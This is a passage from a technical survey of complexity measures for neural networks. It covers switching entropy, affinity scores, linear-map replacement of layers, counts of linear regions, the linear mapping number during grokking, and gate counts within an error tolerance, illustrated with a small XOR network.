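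4. On the remaining data, take the probability p that the classifier gave to the state that actually occurred, and average −log₂ p. Swap the parts and repeat, so that every sample gets a prediction from a classifier that has not seen it.
5. Add up the results for all neurons.

For f, if zero counts as off, the first neuron contributes 0.81 bits of uncertainty. When it is off, the second neuron is always off. When it is on, which has probability ¾, the second neuron is on with probability ⅓, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The total is 0.81 + ¾ × 0.92 = 1.5 bits.

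A classifier that misses a dependency between neurons makes the estimate too high. With unlimited data, the method gives an upper bound, so the lowest result among several classifiers is the closest to the true value. With limited data, neither is guaranteed. The order of the neurons should not affect the result, so repeating the calculation in another order is a useful check, but it can't reveal a dependency that the classifier misses in every order.

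Janik tested the method on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins whose entropy physicists can calculate exactly. For 400 spins at the critical temperature, the method estimated about 171 bits from 20,000 samples, close to the exact value of 170. Counting patterns in that many samples can give at most log₂ 20,000, or 14.3 bits. *On the linear scaling of entropy vs. energy in human brain activity* (2024), which applies the method to brain scans, likewise reports that counting severely underestimates entropy.

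Entropy is harder to estimate when bits depend on each other through XOR. Janik generated 100 random bits and added 50 more, each the XOR of two of the others, so the true entropy was 100 bits. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, failed to detect the dependency and estimated 151 bits. Boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, estimated 122 bits with 100 trees, 113 with 200 and 106 with 400. When the extra bits were ANDs or ORs instead, both classifiers' estimates were within 1.3 bits of the true entropy.

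Janik and Witaszczyk used 100 trees for their neural networks. If neurons depend on each other in XOR-like ways, the estimated entropies are too high and the estimated total correlations too low. In the Ising test, 200 trees overfitted and gave a less accurate result than 50, so more trees are not always better.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies the same C filters at every position of an image. Janik and Witaszczyk treat each position as a separate sample, so N images of H × W positions give N·H·W samples of C binary variables. For a layer with 64 filters and 8 × 8 positions, 10,000 images give 640,000 samples.

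The entropy then describes the filters' behaviour at one position rather than the layer's effect on the whole image. Applying the same filters at more positions doesn't by itself increase the entropy or the number of weights. The measure also ignores whether neighbouring positions switch together. Neighbouring patches overlap, so the samples carry less information than the same number of independent samples would.

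### The ResNet-56 experiments

Janik and Witaszczyk's main experiments use ResNet-56, an image classifier with 56 layers. After an initial convolution, it has three blocks of nine residual cells each, with 16, 32 and 64 filters respectively. Each cell adds its result to its input and applies a ReLU to the sum. Janik and Witaszczyk measured switching at that ReLU.

They trained the same architecture on several datasets with nearly identical settings, so that differences would come from the task:

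- coloured versions of MNIST, of KMNIST (Japanese characters) and of FashionMNIST (clothing);
- harder versions of these and other datasets, in which they cut every image into 16 squares, then shuffled and rotated the squares in the same way throughout;
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain photographs in 10 and 100 classes;
- CIFAR-10 with random labels, which a network can learn only by memorising the images.

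Each dataset had five runs of 100 epochs (passes through the training data), each from different random starting weights. With random labels, three runs memorised the data, reaching training accuracies of 93.7, 98.4 and 99.1 per cent. The other two reached only 24.2 and 33.6 per cent.

In the last block, switching entropy rose with the difficulty of the dataset, and shuffling the squares also raised it. It was highest in networks that memorised random labels and lowest in those that failed to. The measure separated these two groups from their activity, without using the labels.

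The pattern across layers also differed between tasks. Entropy per neuron was roughly constant with depth for coloured MNIST. For CIFAR-10 it rose with depth and then fell near the output, where the network has to reduce its features to ten classes. The fall was much smaller for CIFAR-100. Entropy was fairly high across all layers in the memorising networks.

Janik and Witaszczyk conclude that entropy rises with difficulty because neurons switch more independently, not because each switches more evenly. Average linearity in the last block was close to 0.5 for every dataset, while normalised total correlation fell as the tasks became harder.

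The fall in total correlation supports this conclusion directly, but the average linearity is weaker evidence. A layer with half its neurons always on and half always off also has an average linearity of 0.5, but its entropy is zero. The sum of the single-neuron entropies would show whether individual neurons switched more evenly. The estimator may also introduce error, because trees that miss complicated dependencies would make neurons on harder tasks look more independent than they are.

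In recordings from the visual cortex of mice, the two factors had opposite effects. The neurons switched almost independently, with a normalised total correlation of about 0.02, but their entropy was much lower than in the artificial network because each was active less than 1 per cent of the time. A neuron active 0.7 per cent of the time can contribute at most 0.06 bits.

Ren and colleagues, who estimate the same entropy with a different method, found that it rises with task complexity up to a point and then falls. The two networks that failed to memorise random labels would fit that result.

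### Switching during training

In the last block of ResNet-56, switching entropy rose fastest at the start of training, and effective dimension rose more strongly later. With random labels, this early stage lasted about 30 epochs, much longer than with the other datasets.

Total correlation fell during training, approximately following the power law

T ≈ A / n^α,

where n is the number of epochs and A is a constant.

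| Training data | α |
|---|---|
| Coloured KMNIST | 0.07 |
| Coloured FashionMNIST | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, half the learning rate | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 1.52 |

Ten times as many epochs reduce the total correlation by about 42 per cent when α = 0.24 and by 15 per cent when α = 0.07. The exponent also changes with the learning rate, so it does not describe the dataset alone. The value for random labels comes only from epochs 40 to 80, a single doubling, and many other curves would fit that range about as well as a power law.

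Entropy doesn't always rise steadily. In an 11-layer highway network, where learned gates control how much of a layer's input skips past it, entropy dipped around epoch 7, just before test accuracy jumped. Ren and colleagues found that entropy fell and then rose in most networks without skip connections, but didn't fall in residual networks. Highway networks have a kind of skip connection too, so the presence of such connections can't fully explain the difference.

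Janik and Witaszczyk also trained small fully connected networks on MNIST, with layers of 20 or 40 neurons. In both cases, entropy divided by the number of neurons levelled off near 0.37 during training. They compare this to an earlier finding that the number of linear regions in such networks also levels off, at a normalised value that depends little on width. Each region corresponds to one activation pattern, so the two results are related, but entropy also takes into account how often each pattern occurs.

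### What the value depends on

A deterministic network's input determines its activation pattern, so the pattern's entropy cannot exceed the input's. For f, which has four equally likely inputs, the limit is 2 bits. For 10,000 equally likely images, it is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, however many neurons the network has. In convolutional layers the samples are image positions, so the limit rises to 19.3 bits for the 640,000 samples above.

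This limit applies to the entropy on the dataset. The classifier method estimates the entropy over all the inputs that the dataset was drawn from, and its result can be higher. For example, the figure of 0.37, read as bits per neuron, amounts to an average of 14.8 bits for a layer of 40 neurons, which is above the limit for 10,000 test images. If the measurement used MNIST's 10,000 test images, the value either describes handwritten digits in general or is an overestimate. Anyone reporting a switching entropy should therefore state which of the two entropies it refers to.

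The value also depends on the dataset, so a switching entropy describes a network and a dataset together. Removing (1,1) from the XOR inputs lowers the entropy from 1.5 to 0.92 bits if zero counts as off, and raises it from 0.81 to 0.92 bits if zero counts as on. Janik and Witaszczyk consider this dependence useful because it lets them compare datasets using a fixed architecture.

Neurons that don't affect the output still count toward the entropy. If we add the neuron ReLU(x − y) to f with an outgoing weight of zero, the function stays the same. But if we treat zero as off, each of the four inputs now has its own on/off pattern, so the entropy rises from 1.5 to 2 bits.

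Ren and colleagues address this by isolating the part of the entropy relevant to the task. For a deterministic network, that part equals the mutual information I(Σ; Y), the number of bits of information the activation pattern Σ gives about the label Y. For f, if zero counts as off, this information is 1 bit with or without the extra neuron, because the pattern determines the answer even without it.

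Activation patterns can carry information about the label even if the network has not learned it. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports a test on points in a plane that fall into seven classes, with a label entropy of 2.64 bits. A network with three layers of 25 neurons, trained on shuffled labels, classified only 15.9 per cent of test points correctly, but its activation patterns still carried 2.43 bits of information about the true classes. Points of the same class lie near each other, so any sufficiently fine division of the plane separates the classes fairly well. A control with shuffled labels is needed to distinguish this effect from learning.

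Switching entropy is not a minimal gate count. Janik and Witaszczyk write that they use circuit complexity only as "a heuristic motivation" and do not carry out its usual procedure. For example, the parity network that extends f has 100 neurons for 100 random bits, but the number of ones determines all their states, so the switching entropy is only about 4.4 bits. Rewiring the network so that one neuron computes the sum first removes most of the wires but barely changes the entropy.

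### Scores based on the shape of the activation

Switching entropy needs a clear boundary between on and off, which many current networks lack. In *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026) write several activation functions as the input x multiplied by a gate σ(τx), where σ is the sigmoid. An infinite τ gives ReLU, τ = 1 gives SiLU, and τ = 1.702 closely approximates GELU, which GPT-2 uses. For SiLU, the gate is 0.525 at x = 0.1 and 0.475 at x = −0.1, so calling the first on and the second off would treat a tiny difference as a full switch. For sigmoid neurons, Janik and Witaszczyk suggest a three-state variable (low, roughly linear and high) but did not test it.

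Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023), in *From Alexnet to Transformers*, avoid on/off states altogether. Their affinity score compares an activation function's outputs Y with the best match that an affine map, a linear map plus a constant, can produce from its inputs X:

score = 1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2·Var(Y)).

Here T is the affine map that gives X the same mean and variance as Y. W₂, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest root-mean-square distance that the values of T(X) must move for their distribution to match that of Y. The score is 1 if the activation is linear on the data and approaches 0 as it becomes less linear. For a layer, covariance matrices replace the variances.

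For a single neuron with a rising activation function such as ReLU, the formula simplifies to

score = 1 − √(1 − r),

where r is the correlation between the neuron's inputs and outputs. On the four bit pairs, the first neuron of f returns its input unchanged and scores 1. The second has r = 0.82 and scores 0.57. No convention for ties is needed, and small changes in the bias change the score only slightly.

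Switching entropy can be low for a neuron that is rarely on even when its affinity score indicates strong nonlinearity. Suppose a ReLU neuron's inputs are spread evenly over a range and only the top 1 per cent are positive. Its switching entropy is 0.08 bits, near the minimum, but its affinity score is about 0.08, near maximum nonlinearity. If only the bottom 1 per cent are negative, the entropy is the same but the affinity score is above 0.99. The score is undefined for a neuron that is always off, because Y has no variance.

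Bouniot and colleagues calculated scores for well-known image classifiers on 50,000 images from the ImageNet dataset. From 2012 until 2020, activations in newer designs tended to be more linear on average. Vision transformers then reversed the trend and were the most nonlinear models in the comparison. Training also changes the score. The last layers of one network were almost linear before training and less so afterwards.

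In several families of models, some statistic of the scores predicted accuracy better than depth, size or number of operations did. But each family had only five to nine models, and Bouniot and colleagues chose the best-fitting statistic for each, so these correlations may not hold for new models.

In residual networks, their scores were near 1 for ReLUs directly after the addition in a residual cell and much lower for ReLUs inside the cell. Janik and Witaszczyk measured the ReLUs after the addition in their ResNet-56 experiments. A ReLU there can switch often and still be almost linear if the negative numbers it cuts off are small, so their entropies may be a poor measure of how much the ReLU changes the values passing through it.

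### Replacing a layer with a linear map

Another option is to measure how much worse a model performs without the nonlinearity. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) does this for the feed-forward networks in transformers. For each layer, Balogh records the feed-forward network's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens, fits the best linear map between them, and replaces the network with this map. Balogh then measures the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

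| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

This test works with any activation function, and it doesn't count neurons that have no effect on the output. For the XOR network f, whose best linear replacement returns 0.5 on every input, it would correctly show that the nonlinearity is essential. But it replaces one layer at a time, and the separate effects may not add up to the effect of replacing several layers together. If two layers do the same job, replacing either one alone could have little effect because the other remains.

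The need for nonlinearity also depended on context. Balogh listed tokens for which the linear map did badly in one set of Wikipedia articles and tested the same tokens in other articles. How badly the map did on a token in the first set was almost uncorrelated with how badly it did in the second (r = 0.04).

Balogh also replaced four layers of GPT-2 Medium at once and trained the model further, which improved its perplexity by 10.2 per cent over the original. Further training without any replacement improved perplexity by 14.8 per cent, so removing the nonlinearity completely seems to have reduced the gain, although Balogh concludes that the nonlinearity in these layers was harmful. Only a version that could choose between the linear map and the original network for each token did better than further training alone, improving perplexity by 17.3 per cent over the original.

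## Count the linear pieces of the learned function

Replacing a layer with a linear map tests whether one linear map is enough for that layer. A ReLU network as a whole uses many linear maps, each on a different piece of the input space, and counting these pieces gives another measure of complexity. Unlike switching entropy, this count weights every piece equally, however much of the data it covers.

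### How a ReLU network divides its inputs

For a fixed activation pattern, a ReLU network computes a linear map plus a constant. The inputs that produce that pattern form a linear region, and crossing into a neighbouring region usually switches one neuron on or off.

In a network with one hidden layer and two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line. A new line that crosses k earlier lines at k different points has k + 1 segments, and each segment cuts a region in two. Ten lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56 regions. Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, give the general formula, which goes back to Schläfli. For n neurons and d inputs, the maximum is

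C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons out of n. For n = 10 and d = 2, this is 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible on/off patterns, so at least 968 of them never occur. With ten or more inputs, all 1,024 can occur.

The XOR network f has two neurons, so it could have four regions. But its two lines are parallel, which leaves three.

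| Region | Neurons on | f(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y < 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 < x + y < 1 | first | x + y |
| x + y > 1 | both | 2 − x − y |

The four bit pairs are the corners of the unit square. Only the line x + y = 1 crosses the interior of the square, so f has two regions there. The oversized network g has five regions in the plane and the same two in the square.

In deeper networks, a second-layer neuron receives a different linear function of the input in each first-layer region, so its boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer boundary. The same neuron can also switch on or off in many separate places, so adding layers can produce a very large number of regions.

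### Why pieces are not gates

Two ReLU neurons can compute the tent-shaped function

tent(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. If we feed the result into a second copy, that copy's input runs from 0 to 1 and back again, so its output traces two tents, or four pieces. Each further copy doubles the number. Ten copies make a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces, using 20 neurons and 40 wires. With three neurons per layer, the construction that Takai and colleagues describe folds the interval into three at each step, so ten layers give 59,049 pieces with 30 neurons. A network with one hidden layer would need at least 1,023 neurons just to make 1,024 pieces.

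*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) attributes the advantage of depth to this kind of reuse. Early layers map different parts of the input space to the same values, so whatever the later layers compute applies to all of those parts at once.

A piece count therefore gives only a lower bound on circuit size. N neurons have at most 2^N activation patterns, so a function with 1,024 pieces needs at least ten neurons. The ten-neuron parity network for 1,024 bits, which repeatedly takes absolute values, reaches this limit because its output, as a function of the number of ones, is a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces. The count gives no upper bound, because every linear map has one piece, whether it is the identity or a dense matrix with a million entries.

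Sawtooths are also unusual. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2025) cites results showing that, for randomly chosen weights and under mild conditions, the expected number of linear pieces is at most on the order of the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. For 20 neurons and one input, that is at most on the order of 20 pieces, compared with 1,024 for the sawtooth.

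Takai and colleagues propose a count that ignores repetition. They treat two pieces as equivalent if a shift, rotation or reflection carries one region onto the other and makes the functions on them match. All 1,024 pieces of the sawtooth are equivalent, so the new count is 1. They were motivated by networks whose output doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. These can represent fewer functions than fully connected networks, but with one hidden layer, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs for both. When equivalent pieces are counted only once, the maximum grows only polynomially for the order-independent networks and is the same as before for the fully connected ones.

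This count's weakness is that equivalent regions must have exactly the same size. If the peak of every tent moves from x = 0.5 to x = 0.51, the pieces of the sawtooth have 11 different widths and the count rises from 1 to 11. If the peaks move by slightly different amounts in each layer, the count can reach 1,024. The count is also lower for XOR than for AND on the unit square. The two pieces of the XOR function f are mirror images, so they count as one, while the AND function ReLU(x + y − 1) has a flat piece and a sloping piece, which count as two.

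### Which regions to count, and how hard it is

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions of a linear region in the literature. It illustrates the definitions with a network of six hidden neurons in two layers that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)).

| What counts as a region | Count |
|---|---|
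| Any set of inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| The same, leaving out points and lines | 5 |
| Convex pieces, using as few as possible | 4 |
| Connected open sets on which one formula holds | 3 |
| Connected closed sets on which one formula holds | 3 |
| Distinct formulas, connected or not | 3 |

The last three definitions can give different counts in other examples. The first two definitions depend on the network, and the other four depend only on its function. For example, adding the neuron ReLU(x − y) to f with an outgoing weight of zero raises the number of activation regions in the plane from three to six, but the function still has three pieces. Confusing the definitions has led to mistakes. According to Stargalla and colleagues, one published algorithm for counting closed connected regions doesn't count them correctly, though a small change would make it count open connected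 regions.

Counting regions is hard under all six definitions. For one hidden layer, a program can quickly decide whether there is more than one region by grouping the neurons that switch along the same boundary and checking whether their kinks cancel. But finding the exact number is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The difficulty comes from having many inputs. With two inputs, a thousand neurons make at most 500,501 regions, which a program can list.

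With two hidden layers, even deciding whether the function has more than one piece is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a network:

1. For each variable, four neurons compute a function that is 0 at 0 and 1 and negative everywhere else.
2. For each clause, one neuron returns 1 on bits that violate the clause and 0 on bits that satisfy it.
3. A single neuron in the second layer adds up the functions from step 1, subtracts the results of step 2, adds a small constant and applies a ReLU.

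The output is positive only near bit strings that satisfy the whole formula. If no such string exists, the network returns zero everywhere and its function has one piece. Otherwise the function has at least two. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network of only 801 neurons, so a fast test for a second piece would also be a fast test for whether such a formula can be satisfied.

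Approximating the number of linear pieces is also hard. For networks with n inputs and three or more hidden layers, guaranteeing an estimate within any factor smaller than 2^n + 1 is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function. For 20 inputs, that factor is over a million. The same construction shows that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is hard when they have at least two hidden layers, though it is easy for networks with one hidden layer, such as f and g.

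These results concern the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues point to evidence that trained networks have fewer regions than the maximum, and suggest that this might allow faster algorithms for trained networks.

### The linear mapping number

Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, replace the exact count with a soft one that works for any activation function. Their linear mapping number (LMN) is based on the fact that the output changes linearly as we move in a straight line between two inputs in the same convex region.

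1. Choose N inputs.
2. For each pair, take 21 evenly spaced points on the straight line between them and run the network on each.
3. For each output coordinate, compute r², the squared correlation between the output and the position along the line. Average r² over the coordinates. The result is 1 if every coordinate changes at a constant rate, and 0 if each rises and falls symmetrically.
4. Put these averages in an N × N matrix with ones on the diagonal, and compute its eigenvalues.
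5. Take the absolute values of the eigenvalues and divide each by their sum, which gives shares p₁, …, p_N.
6. Compute S = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i. The LMN is 2^S.

The last two steps are the same as for effective dimension, applied to a different matrix.

Liu and colleagues check the definition on c clusters of equal size, where r² is 1 within each cluster and 0 between clusters. The matrix consists of c blocks of ones along the diagonal, each with N/c rows. A block of ones has a single non-zero eigenvalue, equal to its number of rows. All c shares are therefore 1/c, S is log₂ c and the LMN is c. If the clusters are unequal in size, the LMN is lower than c. For two clusters with 90 and 10 per cent of the inputs, it is 1.38.

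For the XOR network f and the four bit pairs, the matrix is as follows.

| | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Between (0,0) and (1,1) the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so r² is 0. Between (0,1) and (1,0), x + y is always 1 and the output never changes. The formula for r² then divides zero by zero. Entering 1 for the question marks gives an LMN of 2.26, and entering 0 gives 3.46. The value 1 makes more sense because a constant output is a straight line, and because Liu and colleagues want every linear function to have an LMN of 1. On a computer, rounding errors can make a constant output vary slightly, and r² may then be almost any number. Anyone who computes the LMN should test for constant outputs and report how they treated them.

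The LMN depends just as much on the choice of inputs. Without (1,1), f is x + y on the remaining inputs and the lines between them, so the LMN falls from 2.26 to 1. The LMN also can't exceed N, just as the entropy of patterns on a dataset can't exceed the logarithm of the dataset's size.

The straight-line test uses 21 points per line, so it can detect at most 20 pieces on each. If the slope doubles halfway along, r² is still 0.97, so the kink barely affects the LMN. But r² doesn't depend on scale, so a slight bend in an almost constant output can count as much as a large one. The amount of computation also grows with N². With 961 inputs, the test has 461,280 pairs and must run about 9.7 million points through the network.

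### The LMN during grokking

Liu and colleagues used the LMN to study grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but performs well on new inputs only much later. They trained three-layer fully connected networks, with SiLU activations and hidden layers of 100 neurons, on three tasks:

- addition modulo 31, with 961 possible inputs;
- composing two permutations of four items, with 576;
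- bitwise XOR of two five-digit binary numbers, with 1,024.

Liu and colleagues trained each network on 80 per cent of the inputs for 20,000 steps with weight decay, and measured the LMN of the part between the first hidden layer and the outputs.

On all three tasks, the LMN fell steadily from when training accuracy reached 100 per cent until test accuracy did. For addition, the network had memorised the training data by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. Training accuracy stayed constant between these steps, so this change can't be detected from training accuracy alone. Liu and colleagues interpret the fall in the LMN as compression of the learned function.

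However, the result depends on the choice of layer. For addition, the LMN measured from the input embeddings or from the second hidden layer levelled off soon after memorisation and did not reflect the later change. A low LMN also doesn't show that a network has learned the task, since the network was close to linear before training too.

Liu and colleagues compared the LMN with the L2 norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares), which earlier work on grokking had used as a complexity measure. During the fall, the LMN had a nearly linear relationship with the test loss, while the L2 norm had a complicated nonlinear one. A deep network without activation functions always has an LMN of 1, though its L2 norm can take almost any value. Weight decay also directly reduces the L2 norm, so a fall in the norm is weak evidence that the function has become simpler. Still, the comparison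 covers only three small tasks and one network design, and a nearly linear relationship with test loss doesn't show that the LMN measures the amount of computation.

In the XOR task, the LMN unexpectedly rose for a while after the network had generalised, then fell again, with turning points near 15 and 20. The L2 norm showed nothing similar. Liu and colleagues note that 15 is 5 × 3 and 20 is 5 × 4. They suggest that the network switches between treating the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as the same case, which leaves three cases for each of the five digits, and handling all four cases separately.

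The numbers fit, but Liu and colleagues did not inspect the network's internals for either method. It is also unclear why the cases should be added rather than multiplied. If each of the five digits independently selected one of three linear maps, there would be 3⁵ = 243 combinations, not 15.

### Regions near the data

Another way around the hardness of counting is to look only near the data. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, surround each data point with a small set of points at equal distances in both directions along randomly chosen perpendicular axes. They count the neurons whose weighted sum is positive at some of these points and negative at others. For f, a point at (0.5, 0.4) with neighbours 0.2 away along the x and y axes has a count of 1, because x + y ranges from 0.7 to 1.1 and the second neuron switches at 1. A point at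 (0.2, 0.3) has a count of 0. The neighbourhood has to be small in deep networks because later layers can badly distort a large one.

For several image classifiers, this count fell, rose and then fell again during training. During the final fall, the boundaries between regions moved away from the training points and gathered around the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. In one run, which trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST digits, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. At about the same time, the network started to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors.

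Patel and Montúfar give this idea a precise definition. They add random noise with standard deviation σ to the biases, so that a tiny change in a bias can't abruptly change the result. They then define local complexity as the expected amount of region boundary per unit of volume, averaged over the data. With two inputs, this is a length per unit of area. They derive the approximation

LC ≈ Σ_i E[ ‖∇z_i(x)‖ · ρ_i(z_i(x)) · a_i(x) ],

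where z_i(x) is neuron i's weighted sum without its bias and ∇z_i is its gradient. The function ρ_i is a normal density with standard deviation σ, centred on the value at which the neuron switches, and a_i(x) is 1 if active neurons connect neuron i to the output and 0 otherwise. A neuron therefore contributes most when the data lie close to its boundary.

For f, with inputs spread evenly over the unit square and very little noise, the local complexity is √2, or about 1.41, which is the length of the diagonal x + y = 1. Splitting the second neuron into two half-strength copies would leave f unchanged but double its local complexity, because the noise moves the copies' boundaries apart. Local complexity thus fails the requirement that a measure of a function have the same value for every network that computes the function.

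Patel and Montúfar also prove that local complexity limits how steeply the output changes near the data, which may explain why robustness improves as local complexity falls. But the limit also depends on how strongly later layers can amplify a change, and training alters that too. They report that local complexity and steepness can have a more complicated relationship in practice.

de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, connect these findings with the LMN. They propose that networks first fit the training data quickly and then slowly compress what they have learned, which reduces the number of regions. They describe three ways for this to happen. Two boundaries can turn until they no longer cross, like the parallel lines of f, a boundary can move out of the input space altogether, or several boundaries can merge into one.

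De Mello Koch and Ghosh did not count regions in their own experiments, so those experiments don't test this geometric account. They trained small transformers on division modulo 96 and on composing permutations of five items, and measured how much information a hidden layer retained about the input. In the division task, training error vanished after about 5,000 steps, but test accuracy reached its maximum only at about 100,000. The retained information started to fall at roughly the time the network began to generalise. The experiments of Humayun and colleagues can't show whether the account is correct either, because a fall in the count near the training points could mean that regions have disappeared or only that they have moved towards the decision boundary.

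## Count gates within an error tolerance

A count of linear pieces gives a lower bound on circuit size but no upper bound. To get an upper bound on the number of gates, we first have to decide what it means for a Boolean circuit to compute a function of real numbers.

### Approximate circuits

A Boolean circuit with k input bits has at most 2^k different outputs, but the XOR network f takes every value from 0 to 1 as x and y range over the unit square. A circuit can therefore only approximate f, and the number of gates it needs depends on the error we allow.

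*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2026; first released in November 2025) defines C(f, ε) as the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates f within ε. The circuit takes the binary digits of the inputs and returns binary digits of the output. The error can be the root-mean-square error over a distribution of inputs or the largest error on any input. Multiplying the output by a constant adds no gates, because it only changes how we read the digits.

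For the XOR network, a simple circuit keeps k binary digits of x and k of y, and adds them with 9k − 5 gates. If the sum is below 1, the sum is the answer. Otherwise the answer is 2 minus the sum, which the circuit gets (to within one unit in the last digit) by flipping every digit after the point. Flipping takes 4k gates, for a total of 13k − 5. The error is at most 2^(1−k), so this circuit needs 99 gates for an error within 0.01 and 268 for an error within one millionth. The oversized network g computes the same function on the unit square, so it has the same C(f, ε).

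Most functions are more expensive to refine than this. Jacot describes the growth by a rate γ, for which

C(f, ε) ≤ c·ε^(−γ)

for every ε and some constant c. Halving the error then multiplies the permitted number of gates by 2^γ, which is 4 for γ = 2 and about 1,000 for γ = 10. The gate count for f grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so the bound holds for every γ above zero. At the other extreme, suppose all we know about a function of ten inputs is that it never changes faster than they do. A table of its values on a fine enough grid has on the order of ε^(−10) entries, so the guaranteed rate is 10.

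For a fixed γ, let M_γ(f) be the smallest number M such that C(f, ε) ≤ (M/ε)^γ for every ε. Doubling f doubles M_γ(f), because multiplying by a constant doesn't add to the gate count.

### Why averages stay cheap above γ = 2

Suppose we want to compute the average of 1,000 functions, each with M_γ at most 1. Building a circuit for each and adding the results takes about 1,000 times as many gates as computing one function. Jacot proves that if γ is greater than 2, a far smaller circuit exists, because the average has M_γ at most c_γ, a constant that depends on γ but not on the number of functions. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, so this bound means that the set of functions with M_γ at most 1 is convex up to a constant.

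The proof uses random sampling. Averaging n randomly chosen functions gives an error of about 1/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε² functions. Jacot calls γ > 2 the "Harder than Monte Carlo" regime, after the standard name for such sampling. Sampling alone still takes too many gates. With γ = 4 and ε = 1/8, each function takes 4,096 gates, so the 64 functions needed take 262,144.

To do better, we write each function as a crude approximation plus corrections,

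A₀ + (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + …,

where the circuit A_k has an error of at most 2^(−k). The correction at level k is at most 3·2^(−k) in size. Small corrections contribute little randomness, so a few samples of them are enough, and these are the expensive ones. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers for γ = 4 and ε = 1/8 are as follows.

| Error of each circuit | Gates in each | Circuits sampled | Gates in total |
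|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 512 | 512 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 1/4 | 256 | 8 | 2,048 |
| 1/8 | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |

All four levels together take 7,680 gates, less than twice as many as a single function at full accuracy. The complete construction needs more samples at each level and some gates for the additions, but these increase the total by only a constant factor. Because a random choice of circuits has a small error on average, at least one choice also has a small error, and using that choice gives a circuit with no randomness.

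The condition γ > 2 comes from the last column. The total at level k is proportional to 2^((γ−2)k/2), which grows with k only if γ > 2. If γ > 2, the most accurate level dominates and the sum is of order ε^(−γ), as for one function. If γ < 2, the crude levels dominate and the sum is of order ε^(−2), which is larger than ε^(−γ). The constant c_γ in the proof grows without limit as γ approaches 2.

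Convexity is useful because if no small change can improve a solution to a convex problem, no other solution is better. The minimum circuit size problem, which is to find the smallest circuit directly, lacks this property.

### A measure on the weights

Circuits are discrete, so training can't adjust them gradually. Jacot therefore looks for a quantity that depends smoothly on a network's weights and still limits circuit size. The setting is a residual network, and the simple form of the measure is

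R_lin = Σ |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖.

Here θ_i is a weight or bias, ∂f/∂θ_i is the derivative of the output with respect to it, and the double bars stand for the root mean square over the data. A large weight contributes little if the output barely depends on it.

The formula also works for networks without residual connections. For f, with inputs spread evenly over the unit square, the outgoing weight of −2 contributes 2 × 0.29 = 0.58 and the bias contributes 1.41. The contributions of all seven non-zero weights and biases total 6.23. The oversized network g has the same total, because two half-strength copies of a neuron contribute as much as the original and neurons that are always off contribute nothing. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the total either.

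Computing R_lin requires a separate derivative for each example. Training software normally returns the derivative averaged over a batch, in which positive and negative values cancel. For example, a derivative that is +1 on half the examples and −1 on the rest averages to zero, but its root mean square is 1.

To see how R_lin limits the number of connections, we delete weights at random:

1. Multiply each weight θ_i by P_i/λ_i, where P_i is a random whole number from a Poisson distribution with mean λ_i. The weight keeps its mean, and its variance is θ_i²/λ_i. It becomes zero whenever P_i is zero.
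2. Write s_i for |θ_i|·‖∂f/∂θ_i‖. If the output responds linearly to small changes in the weights, the mean squared error is about Σ s_i²/λ_i, because independent errors add in squares.
3. A weight survives with probability 1 − e^(−λ_i), which is at most λ_i. The expected number of survivors is therefore at most Σ λ_i.
4. Choose λ_i = s_i·R_lin/ε². The mean squared error is then ε², and Σ λ_i is R_lin²/ε².

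For R_lin = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 100/0.01 = 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. If it has a million weights that contribute equally, each is kept with a probability of about 1 per cent, and the kept weights become about 100 times as large. Each remaining connection needs a number of gates that grows only with the number of digits, so the circuit size is of order R_lin²/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

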